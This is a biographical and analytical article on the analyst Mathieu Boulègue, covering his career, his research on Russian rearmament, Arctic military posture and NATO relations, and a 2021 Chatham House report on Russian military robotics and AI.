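# Mathieu Boulègue: career, research on Russia's armed forces, and writing on Russian military AI

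## Education, consulting work and research posts

Mathieu Boulègue is an analyst of Russian military affairs. He studied in France and Britain, worked in political-risk consulting, and then became a fellow at Chatham House, a policy research institute in London that has published most of his long papers. He also writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. Most of his work concerns Russia's armed forces and defense industry, the war in Ukraine, Russia's relations with NATO and China, and military activity in the Arctic and Antarctic. Some institutions spell his name Boulegue, without the accent.

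Little of this work is about AI, which appears in none of the summaries of his research interests that accompanied his work in 2020, 2021, 2024 and 2025. He approaches it through the arms industry. Building drones that can navigate or pick out targets by themselves requires advanced chips, engineers, money and manufacturers willing to try new designs, and Boulègue has studied Russia's arms makers since at least 2017. In *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025), he blamed the industry's difficulty in building anything really new on sanctions, the demands of the war in Ukraine and much older faults, including labour shortages and poor quality control. His main link to military AI is *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a Chatham House report that he edited and co-wrote with Samuel Bendett, Margarita Konaev and others. Bendett and Konaev specialised in military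 AI, while Chatham House introduced Boulègue as a researcher on Eurasian security and on Russia's domestic and foreign policy.

### Studies and the AESMA years

Boulègue graduated from Sciences Po Toulouse, a French institute of political studies, and took an MA in International Conflict Studies at King's College London. The organisers of Project CONNECT (2020), an online series of expert briefings, listed both degrees when they introduced him as a speaker on 1 July 2020. Chatham House has since repeated them, always without years. Both also say he trained as a policy and security analyst in post-Soviet affairs.

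Before joining Chatham House, he was a partner and director of Eurasian affairs at AESMA, a consultancy in risk management and strategic research. In an undated profile from those years, the European Leadership Network, a European security group, gave his title as Eurasia project manager and described him as the partner in charge of developing AESMA's activities in Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. The work covered what the firm called business diplomacy and geo-security, along with research and analysis. The same profile is the source for his membership of CAPE-Sogdiane, an advocacy think tank for Eurasian and post-Soviet studies, which can therefore be dated only to his time at AESMA.

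On 20 June 2017, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted Boulègue, then a partner at the consultancy AESMA, for a talk on the Russian arms industry. According to CSIS's announcement, *The Russian Military-Industrial Complex* (2017), he was to discuss the industry's growing production of civilian goods, the role of Russia's Military-Industrial Commission in decisions, and recent changes in industrial strategy.

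According to the Washington Free Beacon article *Russian Industry Struggling in The Face of Privatization*, Boulègue told the audience that the companies with the best lobbies pushed their interests forward, though they did not necessarily have the best designs. He expected oil and gas companies to adapt to civilian markets more easily than missile makers. He warned that even the firms that adapted would not invest in research and development, because they lacked the money. He was still working for a private consultancy when he said this, eight years before he made the industry's weak record on research a central theme of his 2025 paper.

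### Chatham House

Boulègue belongs to the Russia and Eurasia Programme at Chatham House, the common name of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a charity that dates its work to 1920. Chatham House defines the programme's field as Russia, Central Asia and the Eastern Partnership states, the six former Soviet republics, including Ukraine, that the European Union's Eastern Partnership policy covers. Chatham House takes no institutional positions and its authors are responsible for what they publish, so the judgements in a paper by Boulègue are his own.

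He joined Chatham House some time after the CSIS talk of June 2017, probably by May 2018, when the programme published *Russia's New State Armament Programme* (Connolly and Boulègue, 2018), a study of Russia's weapons-buying plans that he wrote with the economist Richard Connolly. The publication doesn't prove he had joined, since think tanks can also publish outsiders. The first dated record of his title is from 3 December 2019, when the defence committee of the French National Assembly heard him as a research fellow of Chatham House. He spoke at a round table, open to the press, on whether Russia was an enemy, a rival or a partner, alongside Kevin Limonier, who taught geopolitics at the University of Paris VIII, and Jean-Sylvestre Mongrenier of the Institut Thomas More (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 23*, 2019).

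As a research fellow at the think tank, Boulègue led its work on the Arctic, focusing on military questions and Russia's ability to project power there. In his Project CONNECT briefing, he spoke for half an hour about how the Russian armed forces and arms industry were preparing for the coronavirus pandemic, and took questions for another half hour.

He was still a research fellow in September 2021, when the technology report came out. Chatham House's *Explaining the militarization of Russian polar politics*, a September 2022 video about Russia's aims in the polar regions, lists him as a senior research fellow. The institute updated the video's page in January 2023, so he may have received the title a few months after the video came out. He was also a senior research fellow when he and Klaus Dodds wrote *Ukraine*, an article about how the invasion of Ukraine affected the governance of Antarctica.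 According to the biography printed with the article, he was responsible for all of Chatham House's Arctic and Antarctic work.

Boulègue became a consulting fellow between September 2022 and July 2024. Chatham House used that title in the author notes to a July 2024 paper on how Russia planned to rebuild its forces (Boulègue, Lee and colleagues, 2024), and referred to his leadership of Arctic research in the past tense.

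The new title tied him less closely to the institute. A consulting fellow contributes to a programme as an outside specialist and can earn a living elsewhere, as other members of the Russia and Eurasia Programme have done. In January 2018, Keir Giles was both a senior consulting fellow there and a director of the Conflict Studies Research Centre, a separate group of experts on Eurasian security, according to the author note in Giles (2018), *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*. John Lough, an associate fellow, has a similar arrangement. He also consults for Highgate, a strategic advisory firm, and holds a research post at another think tank, according to Chatham House's *John Lough*.

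Boulègue has continued to publish substantial work under this arrangement. He wrote the 2024 paper's conclusion and its chapter on the arms industry and military innovation, while specialists from other institutions covered subjects such as air power and the navy. He wrote the 2025 paper alone, drawing on his interviews with researchers and an online workshop that Chatham House held in December 2024. Anonymous reviewers commented on the text, and the institute's staff edited it.

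The Russia Strategic Initiative funded the 2025 paper. It is part of US European Command, the Stuttgart headquarters that directs American forces in Europe. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the US government. Its conclusions are still directly useful to the sponsor, since Boulègue ends by advising Western governments to encourage the decline of Russia's arms industry through tighter export controls and other measures. In his policy papers he advises one side in a conflict, and it makes sense to read his forecasts of Russian weakness with that in mind. Advising that side also gives him a reason not to understate the threat, and in the 2025 paper he insists that Russian weapons remain dangerous.

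### CEPA, the Wilson Center and Audere

Boulègue is a non-resident senior fellow in CEPA's Transatlantic Defense and Security programme, which means he is attached to the think tank but does not work in its offices as regular staff. CEPA says in *Transatlantic Defense and Security* that the programme aims to help the United States and its closest allies keep their strategic edge, strengthen Euro-Atlantic institutions and promote American engagement in European security.

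He has also been a Global Fellow at the Polar Institute of the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. The Polar Institute, founded in 2017, published Boulègue's *The Impact of the War Against Ukraine on Russia's Arctic Posture*, another study funded by the Russia Strategic Initiative. The Wilson Center's biography, *Mathieu Boulègue*, describes him as a freelance researcher and consultant.

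Boulègue earns part of his living from commercial intelligence, which means gathering information for companies about their partners, rivals and markets. Jordan Center's *Mathieu Boulegue*, from New York University's centre for Russian studies, lists him as associate director with Audere International, an intelligence and investigations company. According to the firm's own account, Audere Group's *Mathieu Boulègue*, he has worked for many years for public and private clients on corporate intelligence, geopolitical risk and due diligence (checking the record of a person or company before a client does business with them), covering Russia, Ukraine and the rest of the former Soviet Union. This is close to the work he did at AESMA before joining Chatham House, so he returned to an earlier trade when he became a consulting fellow.

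Dated sources from 2026 confirm only Boulègue's link with CEPA. He published the report *Frontline Arctic* (2026) there on 14 September, and in an article of 12 November, *Russia* (2026), he called the country the primary security threat to US and NATO interests in the region. These bylines show that he still writes for CEPA, but his title of senior fellow comes from its undated team list. The latest dated evidence for his Chatham House consulting fellowship is the author note of July 2025.

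The evidence for the Wilson Center and Audere posts comes from undated biographies. All of them call him a consulting fellow at Chatham House, so they must date from after September 2022, though the posts may have begun earlier. Audere's profile of him appeared beside company bulletins from April 2025, which suggests that the firm still displayed it that spring. The Wilson Center fellowship is harder to date. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, lists it with his CEPA and Chatham House posts in *Mathieu Boulegue*, but a contributor biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia lists only the other two. The fellowship may have ended or not yet started when the FPRI biography was written, or it may have been left out to keep the biography short.

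### Terms

OPK is the Russian abbreviation for the country's military-industrial complex, meaning its arms makers, design bureaus and defence research institutes. The state armament programme, or GPV, is Russia's multi-year plan for buying and modernising weapons. In 2018 the newly approved programme was due to run to 2027, and during the war officials began drafting another for 2025 to 2034. A remote-controlled system is an uncrewed vehicle or weapon that a human operator steers from a distance. An autonomous system carries out some or all of a task, such as navigation or target selection, without an operator directing each step. Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve the machine's key decisions, above all the use of force. An autonomous weapon can still require this approval. For example, a drone may fly itself to an area and find a vehicle there, but wait for a person's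 permission to strike.

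## Research on Russian rearmament, the Arctic and NATO

Boulègue has written mostly about the weapons Russia can afford and build, its forces in the Arctic, and its disputes with the West. These subjects overlap. For example, several of the missiles whose purchase he discussed in 2018 also appear in his 2019 account of the defences on Russia's northern coast.

### Rearmament

In December 2017 Vladimir Putin approved a ten-year weapons procurement plan, GPV 2027, and five months later Connolly and Boulègue published their estimate of what it would give the Russian armed forces. Because the plan is classified, they reconstructed it from officials' statements, press reports, known contracts and federal budgets, and treated the headline sums as a rough guide. Neither signed individual chapters, so the forecasts are attributed to both.

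The defence ministry was to get about 19 trillion roubles ($306 billion) for buying, repairing and developing weapons between 2018 and 2027, with roughly another trillion going to factories and storage. The previous programme, GPV 2020, had also allotted 19 trillion for weapons, but a rouble in 2018 bought about half of what it had bought in 2011. The new plan was therefore smaller in real terms, and easier to pay for. Under GPV 2020, Russia had spent only about 9 trillion roubles by the end of 2017, and at that year's pace it would have reached 13.5 trillion by 2020.

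Connolly and Boulègue tested whether Russia could afford the new programme in a pessimistic scenario, in which the economy grew by 2 per cent a year and military spending fell from about 5 per cent of GDP to 4 per cent, its post-Soviet average. If weapons orders kept their recent share of military spending, around 41 per cent, they would still total some 17 trillion roubles by 2027.

They based their forecast of what the money would buy on the industry's record since 2011. It had delivered large numbers of aircraft and tanks descended from Soviet designs, but had struggled with almost everything new. Planners had hoped for more than 2,000 T-14 Armata tanks, but the army received only experimental versions. The authors therefore expected the industry to keep producing mostly updated versions of older designs. The ground forces would get almost a quarter of the money, up from 14 per cent, and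 would spend much of it on upgraded T-72, T-80 and T-90 tanks, with perhaps 100 Armatas. The air force would have more than 200 Su-34 bombers and about 200 Su-35 fighters, but few of the newer Su-57s. The navy's share would shrink. It would put long-range Kalibr missiles on small ships and keep its ageing Soviet cruisers in service, because Russian shipyards could not yet build new destroyers or aircraft carriers. Nuclear forces would remain the top priority, and a shortage of transport aircraft would continue to limit operations far from Russia's borders.

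Sanctions and the end of the arms trade with Ukraine explain part of this pattern. Ukrainian firms had supplied ship turbines, helicopter engines and missile components, and Russia was slow to replace them. Dmitry Rogozin, then the deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, called machine tools and microelectronics its two Achilles' heels. But Connolly and Boulègue also blamed incentives inside Russia. The state paid arms makers according to their production costs, so a firm that became more efficient earned less. Orders for proven designs gave firms no reason to pay for research. Young engineers preferred civilian jobs or emigration, and the number of weapons patents had collapsed since the 1990s. Connolly and Boulègue expected military robotics and autonomous systems to have a prominent place in GPV 2027, but thought that building them would require a technological leap. Boulègue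 returned to this gap between Russia's plans and its technology in the 2021 technology report.

His "good enough" judgement starts in this paper, although the phrase came later. Russia's defence ministry counts refurbished weapons as modern, and on that definition 59.5 per cent of the country's arms were modern at the end of 2017. Connolly and Boulègue thought that constant upgrading would bring the forces to "advanced, but not truly modern, standards". This would be enough to defend Russia, assert its interests near its borders and send fairly small forces abroad, but Russia would still be a long way from being able to overwhelm a larger and better-equipped opponent. In *Russia's Military*, a short version for the magazine *The National Interest*, they added that Russia could not afford to produce weapons on the scale of an arms race.

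In 2018, Boulègue described a Russian army that was improving but would still fall short of its strongest rivals. By 2025, he wrote that Russian industry was in regression but would keep making systems "good enough" to pose a sustained threat to Ukraine.

Connolly and Boulègue's forecasts about industry have held up better than those about spending. *Assessment of the Russian Armed Forces State Armament Programme in 2011-2020* (2021), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, found that Russia had met GPV 2020's goal of 70 per cent modern weapons, counting upgraded ones. This is consistent with an industry that is good at improving existing weapons. On spending, Connolly and Boulègue expected Russia to be past the peak of its rearmament. Cooper (2018) similarly expected a shift from intensive renewal of weapons to normal yearly replacement in *The Russian State Armament Programme,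 2018*, a parallel study for the NATO Defense College.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 overturned that expectation. According to Boulègue, Russian defence spending was set to exceed 6 per cent of GDP in 2025 rather than falling towards 4 per cent. The 2018 paper had allowed that the Kremlin might choose to spend more. It had also stated that excessive militarisation was not among the Russian economy's problems, a claim that would have been hard to defend by 2025.

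### The Arctic

In *Russia's Military Posture in the Arctic*, Boulègue (2019) explains why Russia was reopening Soviet bases and building new ones along its northern coast. He begins with the need to protect Russia's ballistic-missile submarines, which must survive a nuclear attack so that Russia can retaliate. They belong to the Northern Fleet, which is based on the Kola Peninsula, beside Norway and Finland, and holds about two-thirds of the Russian navy's nuclear strike capability.

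Russian planners therefore try to keep hostile forces away from the seas around Kola, a Soviet idea known as the Bastion. The fleet aims to control the waters near the peninsula and to stop others from using the sea freely farther out, as far as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. It has layers of missiles for this: S-300s and S-400s against distant aircraft, Oniks and Kalibr cruise missiles against ships and targets on land, and Pantsir and Tor systems to protect the bases at close range. Three heavily armed bases, on Alexandra Land, Kotelny and Novaya Zemlya, extend the air defences and radar cover into the Arctic Ocean. Russia had also opened or rebuilt 14 airfields since 2014.

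Russia also needs to guard the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along its Arctic coast from the Kara Sea to the Bering Strait. Ice used to provide much of the protection. As it melts, the Kremlin sees a new border that it must police, and its submarines lose some of their cover. Many of the rebuilt sites also serve the coastguard and search-and-rescue teams. Boulègue found that the bases were poorly coordinated, long stretches of coast had no radar cover, extreme cold drained batteries, and many of the troops had no real purpose beyond rescue work and protecting the route.

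He concluded that the build-up was, "at least for now, defensive in nature". He wrote that Russia's military leaders had ruled out starting a war in the Arctic, and that Russia mostly kept to international law there because the law favoured it. He also traced the build-up to military reforms that began in 2007, before the wars in Georgia and Ukraine. But at a discussion summarised in the Wilson Center's *Russia’s Military Posture in the European Arctic*, he said that Russia was "doing what Russia does best, securitizing and remilitarizing". His paper describes Russian aircraft rehearsing attacks on a Norwegian radar station at Vardø, and the jamming of GPS signals in northern Norway and Finland during a NATO exercise in 2018. A Bastion that reached the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap would also threaten the sea lanes that American reinforcements would use to reach Europe.

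Boulègue mistakenly placed the base at Tiksi on the Kola Peninsula and counted it as part of the peninsula's defensive perimeter. Tiksi is on the Laptev Sea, more than 3,000 kilometres to the east, where its radar and air defences are much better placed to watch the Northern Sea Route than to protect Kola. The mistake does not affect his broader case, which rests on the fleet and the missiles around it.

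Other analysts interpret the same deployments differently. The National Interest's *How Russia's Military Buildup Is Changing the Arctic* calls them primarily offensive, a screen from behind which Russia can fire missiles at the United States and its allies. It argues that NATO poses no serious threat in the Arctic that could justify them. The weapons alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because a country would want the same screen whether it meant to strike first or only to strike back. Boulègue based his interpretation on his reading of Russian intentions.

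He defended that reading before the defence committee of the French National Assembly in December 2019, when a deputy asked about a reported Arctic test of the Kinzhal hypersonic missile. According to the transcript, *La Russie : ennemie, rivale ou partenaire ?* (Assemblée nationale, 2019), he attached no significance to the location. He said Moscow wanted to shift military tension from the Arctic towards the North Atlantic and the Baltic. He added that the missile depended on the aircraft carrying it, which was easier to shoot down.

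If Russia was on the defensive and wanted calm in the north, negotiation was possible, and Boulègue recommended a military code of conduct for the European Arctic. He saw an opportunity in Russia's chairmanship of the Arctic Council, the region's main intergovernmental forum, from 2021 to 2023. The NATO Defense College published his paper in its research series that July. Russia invaded Ukraine midway through its chairmanship. In June 2022, *The militarization of Russian polar politics* (Boulègue, 2022) extended the analysis to Antarctica and put more weight on Moscow's fear of encirclement by NATO, which the war had heightened.

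By September 2026, when Boulègue published *Frontline Arctic*, Russia's priorities had barely changed. It still wanted to make access difficult for foreign forces, defend its territory in depth and control the Northern Sea Route, which it treats as internal waters although other states dispute this. But it had lost its confidence. In 2019 he had written that Moscow felt stronger in the Arctic than anywhere else on its borders and meant to take advantage of this. In 2026 he found that it felt it was losing control. Finland and Sweden had joined NATO, and the war in Ukraine had worn down the ground forces that were supposed to defend the region.

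Boulègue describes the Arctic as a fortress, a contested space and a frontline. It is a fortress, he argues, because Russian forces are pulling back to protect their own territory and the nearest seas. It is contested because the Kremlin is obsessed with the Northern Sea Route and fears that foreign navies will sail through it to assert their right of passage. It is a frontline, especially between the Barents and Norwegian Seas, because Russia has reason to harass its neighbours there without starting a war, by jamming signals, gathering intelligence or disrupting undersea infrastructure.

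A weaker Russian army makes the region more dangerous because, as Boulègue said at the 2019 hearing, Moscow believes it is militarily inferior to the West and compensates with unconventional methods. He still does not think the Kremlin wants to start a war in the Arctic. But he now reports that it increasingly regards a conflict with NATO as inevitable, which makes any accident at sea or in the air more dangerous.

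China also has a new role in Boulègue's account. At the hearing, he had described a wary relationship in which Russian leaders feared that Chinese power would dilute their own and competed with Beijing for influence in Africa and Latin America. In 2026, he describes joint naval and air activity around Alaska and the Aleutian Islands, which Russia uses to pressure the United States.

He has accordingly moved from recommending the code of conduct to recommending deterrence, and he calls for the US and its allies to achieve technological dominance over Russia and eventually China. Much of this advice depends on his beliefs about how Russia's leaders feel, which outsiders can only infer. The re-creation of the Leningrad Military District, which reorganised command in the European north, is firmer evidence that Russia has changed its plans.

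On 12 November 2026 Boulègue restated the case in an article for readers following the American dispute over Greenland. He agreed with the Trump administration that Russian ships were present across the Arctic, but noted that no surface vessels were apparent near Greenland. He considered the Barents Sea and the Pacific Arctic the areas to watch. He also wrote that Moscow was deploying offensive capabilities because it felt vulnerable, a view that differed from his 2019 assessment.

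### NATO and Europe

In the summer of 2019, President Emmanuel Macron told France's ambassadors that the country should rethink its relationship with Russia. Boulègue and his Chatham House colleague James Nixey criticised Macron's approach in an article that year, and in December Boulègue presented his own view to deputies in Paris.

He told them that Russia's aims had not changed since 1991, and perhaps not since the tsars. It wanted respect as a great power and a privileged say over its former Soviet neighbours. Since the 2000s, however, Moscow had come to see the West as weakening and its own forces as strong enough to take advantage. He argued that Russia's rulers put the survival of their regime first, so they avoided reckless risks and used only as much force as they thought they needed. They had used force when they saw a threat to vital interests (Georgia in 2008, the Donbas in 2014),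 when they were about to lose an ally (Syria), and when they saw a chance that might not come again (Crimea). He said five or six people in a room had made the decision on Crimea.

He also told the committee that part of the Russian establishment already considered itself in open conflict with the West. He conceded that some of this talk was meant to unite the elite and control the public, but said that actions followed from it. In a 2021 chapter for a Chatham House paper on myths about Russia, he disputed the claim that Russia is not in conflict with the West.

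Much of his testimony was about Western failings, which he called sins of laziness. He said analysts mistook tactics such as "hybrid warfare" for Russia's strategy, and governments treated talks as an achievement in themselves. Governments had also deterred themselves from responding to Russian aggression, so they had never learned how much pain Moscow would tolerate. Boulègue called dialogue essential but objected to talks without a goal or consequences for Russia. He said the Kremlin saw conciliatory gestures as an admission of weakness and had no interest in building trust. He argued that Western governments should first agree on a common position, keep sanctions until Russia changed its behaviour, and reject any suggestion that some states were less sovereign than others. In the meantime, he thought talks between militaries on preventing accidents could be useful.

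The committee also heard arguments for engaging with Russia. Its chair, Françoise Dumas, quoted Macron's warning that France would be left with a deeply sterile tension unless it found something useful to do with Russia. Macron wanted a clear-eyed, robust and demanding dialogue. Kevin Limonier, who gave evidence beside Boulègue, argued that Brexit and Donald Trump's statements about the alliance had raised the question of how Europe should defend itself, and that no answer could leave Russia out. He added that Russian rulers had looked to Europe for technology and money since Ivan the Terrible, and he doubted that China could replace Europe in that role. The deputy Joaquim Pueyo thought isolating Russia was unwise, despite the disputes over Crimea and Georgia.

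Another deputy, Louis Aliot, said French farmers were losing a billion euros of trade while goods reached Russia through Brazil, Morocco and Egypt. He argued that France could criticise Moscow and still trade with it, since it did business with China, whose human-rights record he considered worse. He blamed France for the blockade, although Moscow had banned most European food imports in 2014 in retaliation for sanctions.

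Some deputies doubted that Russia was strong enough to justify the alarm. Laurent Furst called Russia a paper tiger with an economy between Spain's and Italy's in size. Boulègue answered that a fake tough guy who could invade a sovereign state was still aggressive. When Natalia Pouzyreff asked whether the committee was overestimating Russia's forces, he drew on his work on rearmament, replying that the Russian army buys its tanks in roubles, so its budget buys much more than the dollar figure suggests. He also doubted that Russia needed Western help to manage China.

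None of the participants wanted to stop talking to Moscow, but they disagreed about whether talking could change Russia's behaviour. On this point, Limonier's argument survives much of Boulègue's criticism, because Europe has to plan its security around Russia even if Russia never cooperates. The 2022 invasion confirmed Boulègue's warning that renewed dialogue would not stop the Kremlin from using force. It is much harder to reconcile with his picture of cautious rulers who use no more force than they need. Before the invasion, Western governments had not tried the tougher deterrence he wanted, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

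## The 2021 report that brought him to military AI

Boulègue came to military AI by asking what Russian arms factories could build. According to the Washington Free Beacon, he wondered in his 2017 talk in Washington whether modernisation meant introducing new systems or keeping obsolete ones going. He said nobody could tell, because the state kept 70 per cent of the military budget secret. He thought the industry had yet to reconcile what it could make with what the army needed and which markets it wanted to supply. The same questions applied to the robots and autonomous systems that Connolly and Boulègue discussed a year later.

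In July 2020 he was still approaching technology through procurement. His Project CONNECT briefing that month also covered trends in Russia's defence industry under the state armament programme to 2027. By September 2021 he had edited a report with one chapter on military robots and another on AI. Putin had meanwhile drawn attention to the subject by declaring 2021 the Year of Science and Technology and naming November the month of AI, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022).

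### Civilian and military industry

In July 2020, Boulègue and Maria Shagina, then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Zurich, also published *Russia Wants Its Civil and Military Sectors to Cooperate* in Defense One, about a government order that energy companies and arms makers combine their research and production. Since the sanctions of 2014, Moscow had pushed companies to replace Western imports with Russian goods, but few of the replacements were high-tech. Energy companies had money for research and needed products such as navigation systems and software. Arms makers had technical skills and needed customers, because the Kremlin had been cutting defence spending since 2015. Officials wanted arms makers to devote 30 per cent of their capacity, and eventually as much as half, to goods with civilian uses.

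A few large state companies managed it. The space corporation Roscosmos built parts for Gazprom's drilling equipment, and the arms conglomerate Rostec agreed to supply a refinery with defences against drones. But most defence companies could not get bank loans to convert their factories, and they knew little about designing or selling commercial products. They were used to putting technical requirements ahead of price and deadlines. Many people in the OPK and the armed forces were reluctant to work with civilians, and some disdained them. Government departments also disagreed about whether arms makers should have guaranteed quotas or compete for orders. Shagina and Boulègue expected matters to get worse, because the pandemic had reduced demand for energy and left the energy companies with less money to share.

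They did not mention AI, and the cooperation they studied was mostly a government effort to get arms makers to sell to civilian companies, whereas an army that wants AI has to draw on commercial chips, software and engineers. Many of the obstacles would be the same, though. Officers who look down on civilian engineers will probably be bad at telling them what the army needs, and an arms maker that cannot get credit will struggle to hire them.

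Katarzyna Zysk, a Norwegian defence scholar, wrote in her chapter of the 2021 report that commercial companies had replaced the arms industry as the main source of new military technology. She added that Russia was unusual among major powers because its state still directed innovation from the top. Russia had tried to adapt by setting up the Advanced Research Foundation, its counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Era, a military technology campus on the Black Sea. Zysk thought it was too early to tell whether they would succeed.

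Shagina and Boulègue advised Washington to watch for Russian purchases of Chinese civilian goods that could also have military uses. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) reports that Russia has since found quite a few alternatives to Western technology.

### Who wrote the report

Bendett and Boulègue wrote the report with four other specialists, and the Russia Strategic Initiative paid for it. Each author was responsible only for their own chapter, but all six wrote and agreed on the summary and recommendations.

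| Chapter | Subject | Author and affiliation in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia's approach to military technology | Mathieu Boulègue, Chatham House |
| 2 | Research and innovation | Katarzyna Zysk, Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies |
| 3 | Putin's "super weapons" | Richard Connolly, Eastern Advisory Group and RUSI |
| 4 | Space systems | Pavel Podvig, Russian Nuclear Forces Project |
| 5 | Military robotics | Samuel Bendett, CNA and the Center for a New American Security |
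| 6 | Military AI | Margarita Konaev, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University |
| 7 | Conclusions and recommendations | All six |

The findings on AI are therefore Konaev's, and most of those on robots are Bendett's. Boulègue provided the context for them by describing Russian strategy and industry.

### Boulègue's chapter

In the opening chapter, Boulègue starts from Russia's sense of military inferiority, which he had described to French deputies in 2019. By 2021, Russia's leaders increasingly counted China among their stronger rivals, along with the United States and NATO. To compete without matching these rivals weapon for weapon, the General Staff and the defence ministry looked for force multipliers, technologies that let an army achieve more with the troops and weapons it has. They also looked for asymmetric methods, which exploit a stronger opponent's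 weak points. For example, jamming the satellite links that an air force relies on can be much cheaper than building an equal air force.

Russia's choices also depend on what its industry can deliver. Boulègue repeated the 2018 paper's point about upgrading old weapons and warned that "new does not always mean modern", since many supposedly new weapons were based on Soviet designs from the 1980s and 1990s. Upgraded equipment filled the gap until a real replacement arrived, and it had the advantage of being proven in battle. He now described the standard for Russian technology as "good enough", meaning that it needed only to contest a stronger opponent's advantage and deny the opponent its use.

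He thought the OPK was capable of innovation. He wrote that it had built a complete industrial base for drones and electronic warfare after the 2008 war with Georgia exposed Russia's shortcomings. His assessment of drones seems generous compared with Bendett's chapter. Bendett found that Russia had widely used short-range reconnaissance drones in Syria but had to send piloted aircraft on strike missions because it had no drones that could hit distant targets. The armed forces acquired their first official combat drone, the Orion, only in late 2020, and Russian industry was still struggling to make the necessary engines and microelectronics.

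Boulègue wrote that Russia had tested experimental systems in Syria since 2015 and, less openly, in Ukraine since 2014, and that engineers from the arms industry had worked alongside the troops in Syria. He thought this experience had been especially useful for command and control, drones and defences against them, mine clearance, electronic warfare and precision-guided weapons. He expected the lessons to influence Russian purchases and doctrine well into the 2020s. Bendett pointed out that such lessons were limited because Russia, like the United States and NATO, had mostly used these technologies against weaker, low-tech opponents. For example, a remote-controlled vehicle that works against insurgents may be useless against an army that can jam its radio link.

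The chapter also covers publicity about new weapons. When Putin presented his new nuclear-capable weapons in March 2018, he gained some of their effect before most of them were ready. Boulègue wrote that with announcements like these "the message itself becomes the weapon", so analysts had to check Russian claims closely. That advice applies well to military AI, because a ministry can easily describe an ordinary remote-controlled machine as AI. Boulègue mentioned AI only once in the chapter, when he listed the subjects his colleagues would cover.

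### The chapters on robots and AI

Zysk and Podvig both found versions of the mismatch that Boulègue had described in 2017. Zysk cited a Russian colonel in charge of military innovation, who admitted in 2014 that industry had developed many robots without asking what the armed forces needed. Most were useless to them. Podvig found that military space programmes also depended more on what industry could offer than on what the military requested.

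By 2021 the defence ministry had clearer requirements, but Bendett found that human operators still remotely controlled nearly all of its drones and ground robots, though the military often called them "robotic" or "autonomous". Officials promised to keep humans in control for now while planning for machines that would eventually fight by themselves, a contradiction that Bendett noted they had not resolved. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had begun mass production of robots with AI that could fight autonomously. He did not identify the robots, and military experts soon debated which ones he could have meant.

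The Uran-9, an armed ground robot the size of a small tank, shows how much work Russia still had to do. Its operator controls it from up to four kilometres away. When the army tried it in Syria in 2018, it repeatedly lost contact with the operator and could not fire effectively while moving. Bendett also reported problems with transporting it and with the operator's view of the surroundings. Some Russian analysts concluded that it should be used only for reconnaissance or low-intensity fighting, since heavy artillery would destroy it in a large battle. The military bought it anyway and announced a unit of 20 to study how to use it.

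Greater autonomy could help with some of these failures, because a vehicle that can steer itself depends less on its radio link. The Advanced Research Foundation was using another robot, the Marker, to test computer vision, self-driving and the control of several machines as a group. Konaev noted that American and Chinese engineers also struggled with autonomous movement over rough ground. She thought the Russian military was quicker than the American one to test unfinished systems in the field, perhaps because it tolerated more accidents or cared less about the laws of war.

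Konaev argued in the AI chapter that Russian strategists saw AI mainly as an aid to methods they already used. They wanted to disrupt an opponent's communications and command, and gain control of information before or early in a war. She focused on electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and information operations.

Konaev's main example from electronic warfare was the RB-109A Bylina, a system for directing jammers. According to Russian news reports, it could identify radios, radars and satellites by itself, choose which to suppress, pick the jamming stations and send them orders. Observers spotted it in the Donbas in the summer of 2018. In April 2020 the newspaper *Izvestiya* reported plans to supply it to military units by 2025 and quoted experts who thought it could make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient. She also cited specialists who doubted that Russia could develop modern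 AI algorithms and expected no sudden improvement in its jamming.

The evidence on information operations was even more tentative. Konaev thought machine learning could help Russia find weaknesses in software, write more convincing phishing emails and fill social media with fake accounts and content. She compared two attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. In 2015 the hackers needed a person to carry out the attack at each substation, but in 2016 their malware found and switched the circuit breakers automatically. This was progress in automation, and Konaev said it remained to be seen what machine learning would add.

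Konaev wrote that Russia had few private AI companies, had trouble keeping skilled people, and depended on semiconductor equipment from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Between 2010 and 2018, American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers did, and 42 times as many on computer vision. These figures come from a study she had co-written for CSET, which analysed 7,095 English-language papers by researchers at Russian institutions. It left out papers in Russian and could not count secret military work. According to CSET, Russia's English-language output in AI-related fields rose sixfold over the same period, from a low base.

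Konaev concluded that Russia did not have to be an AI superpower to use the technology against American and NATO interests. This is close to Boulègue's "good enough" standard. It is plausible for jamming or disinformation, where a crude tool can still do damage, but less convincing for combat robots, since the Uran-9 had not met even a modest standard in Syria.

### Advice to NATO

Boulègue shares responsibility for the recommendations on AI, although others did the research behind them. In the final chapter, the six authors warned of dangers "in both overhyping and downplaying" Russia's advanced systems. Exaggeration could lead Western armies to buy the wrong weapons, while dismissing Russian technology because the country's defence industry was in trouble could leave them unprepared for an inventive use of it. The authors advised governments to check whether Russia could produce a weapon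 in quantity and whether its forces had put it into service.

Such checks have since become harder. Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions between resilience and degradation*, writes that disinformation from all sides saturates the subject, and that Russian secrecy and pressure on those who report on it have made reliable information increasingly scarce.

The authors also advised NATO against copying every Russian system, because it would often be cheaper to disrupt the sensors, data analysis and command links that a missile or drone needs to find its target. Where the allies were ahead, as in autonomous systems, they should share the technology across the alliance and protect it from attack. The authors thought Russia could get better data for training AI by testing its systems in combat. They also thought stronger cyber defences would not be enough against the psychological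 and social effects of AI-aided information warfare. They wanted future arms control talks to cover nuclear weapons such as the Sarmat missile, but proposed no limits on autonomous weapons.

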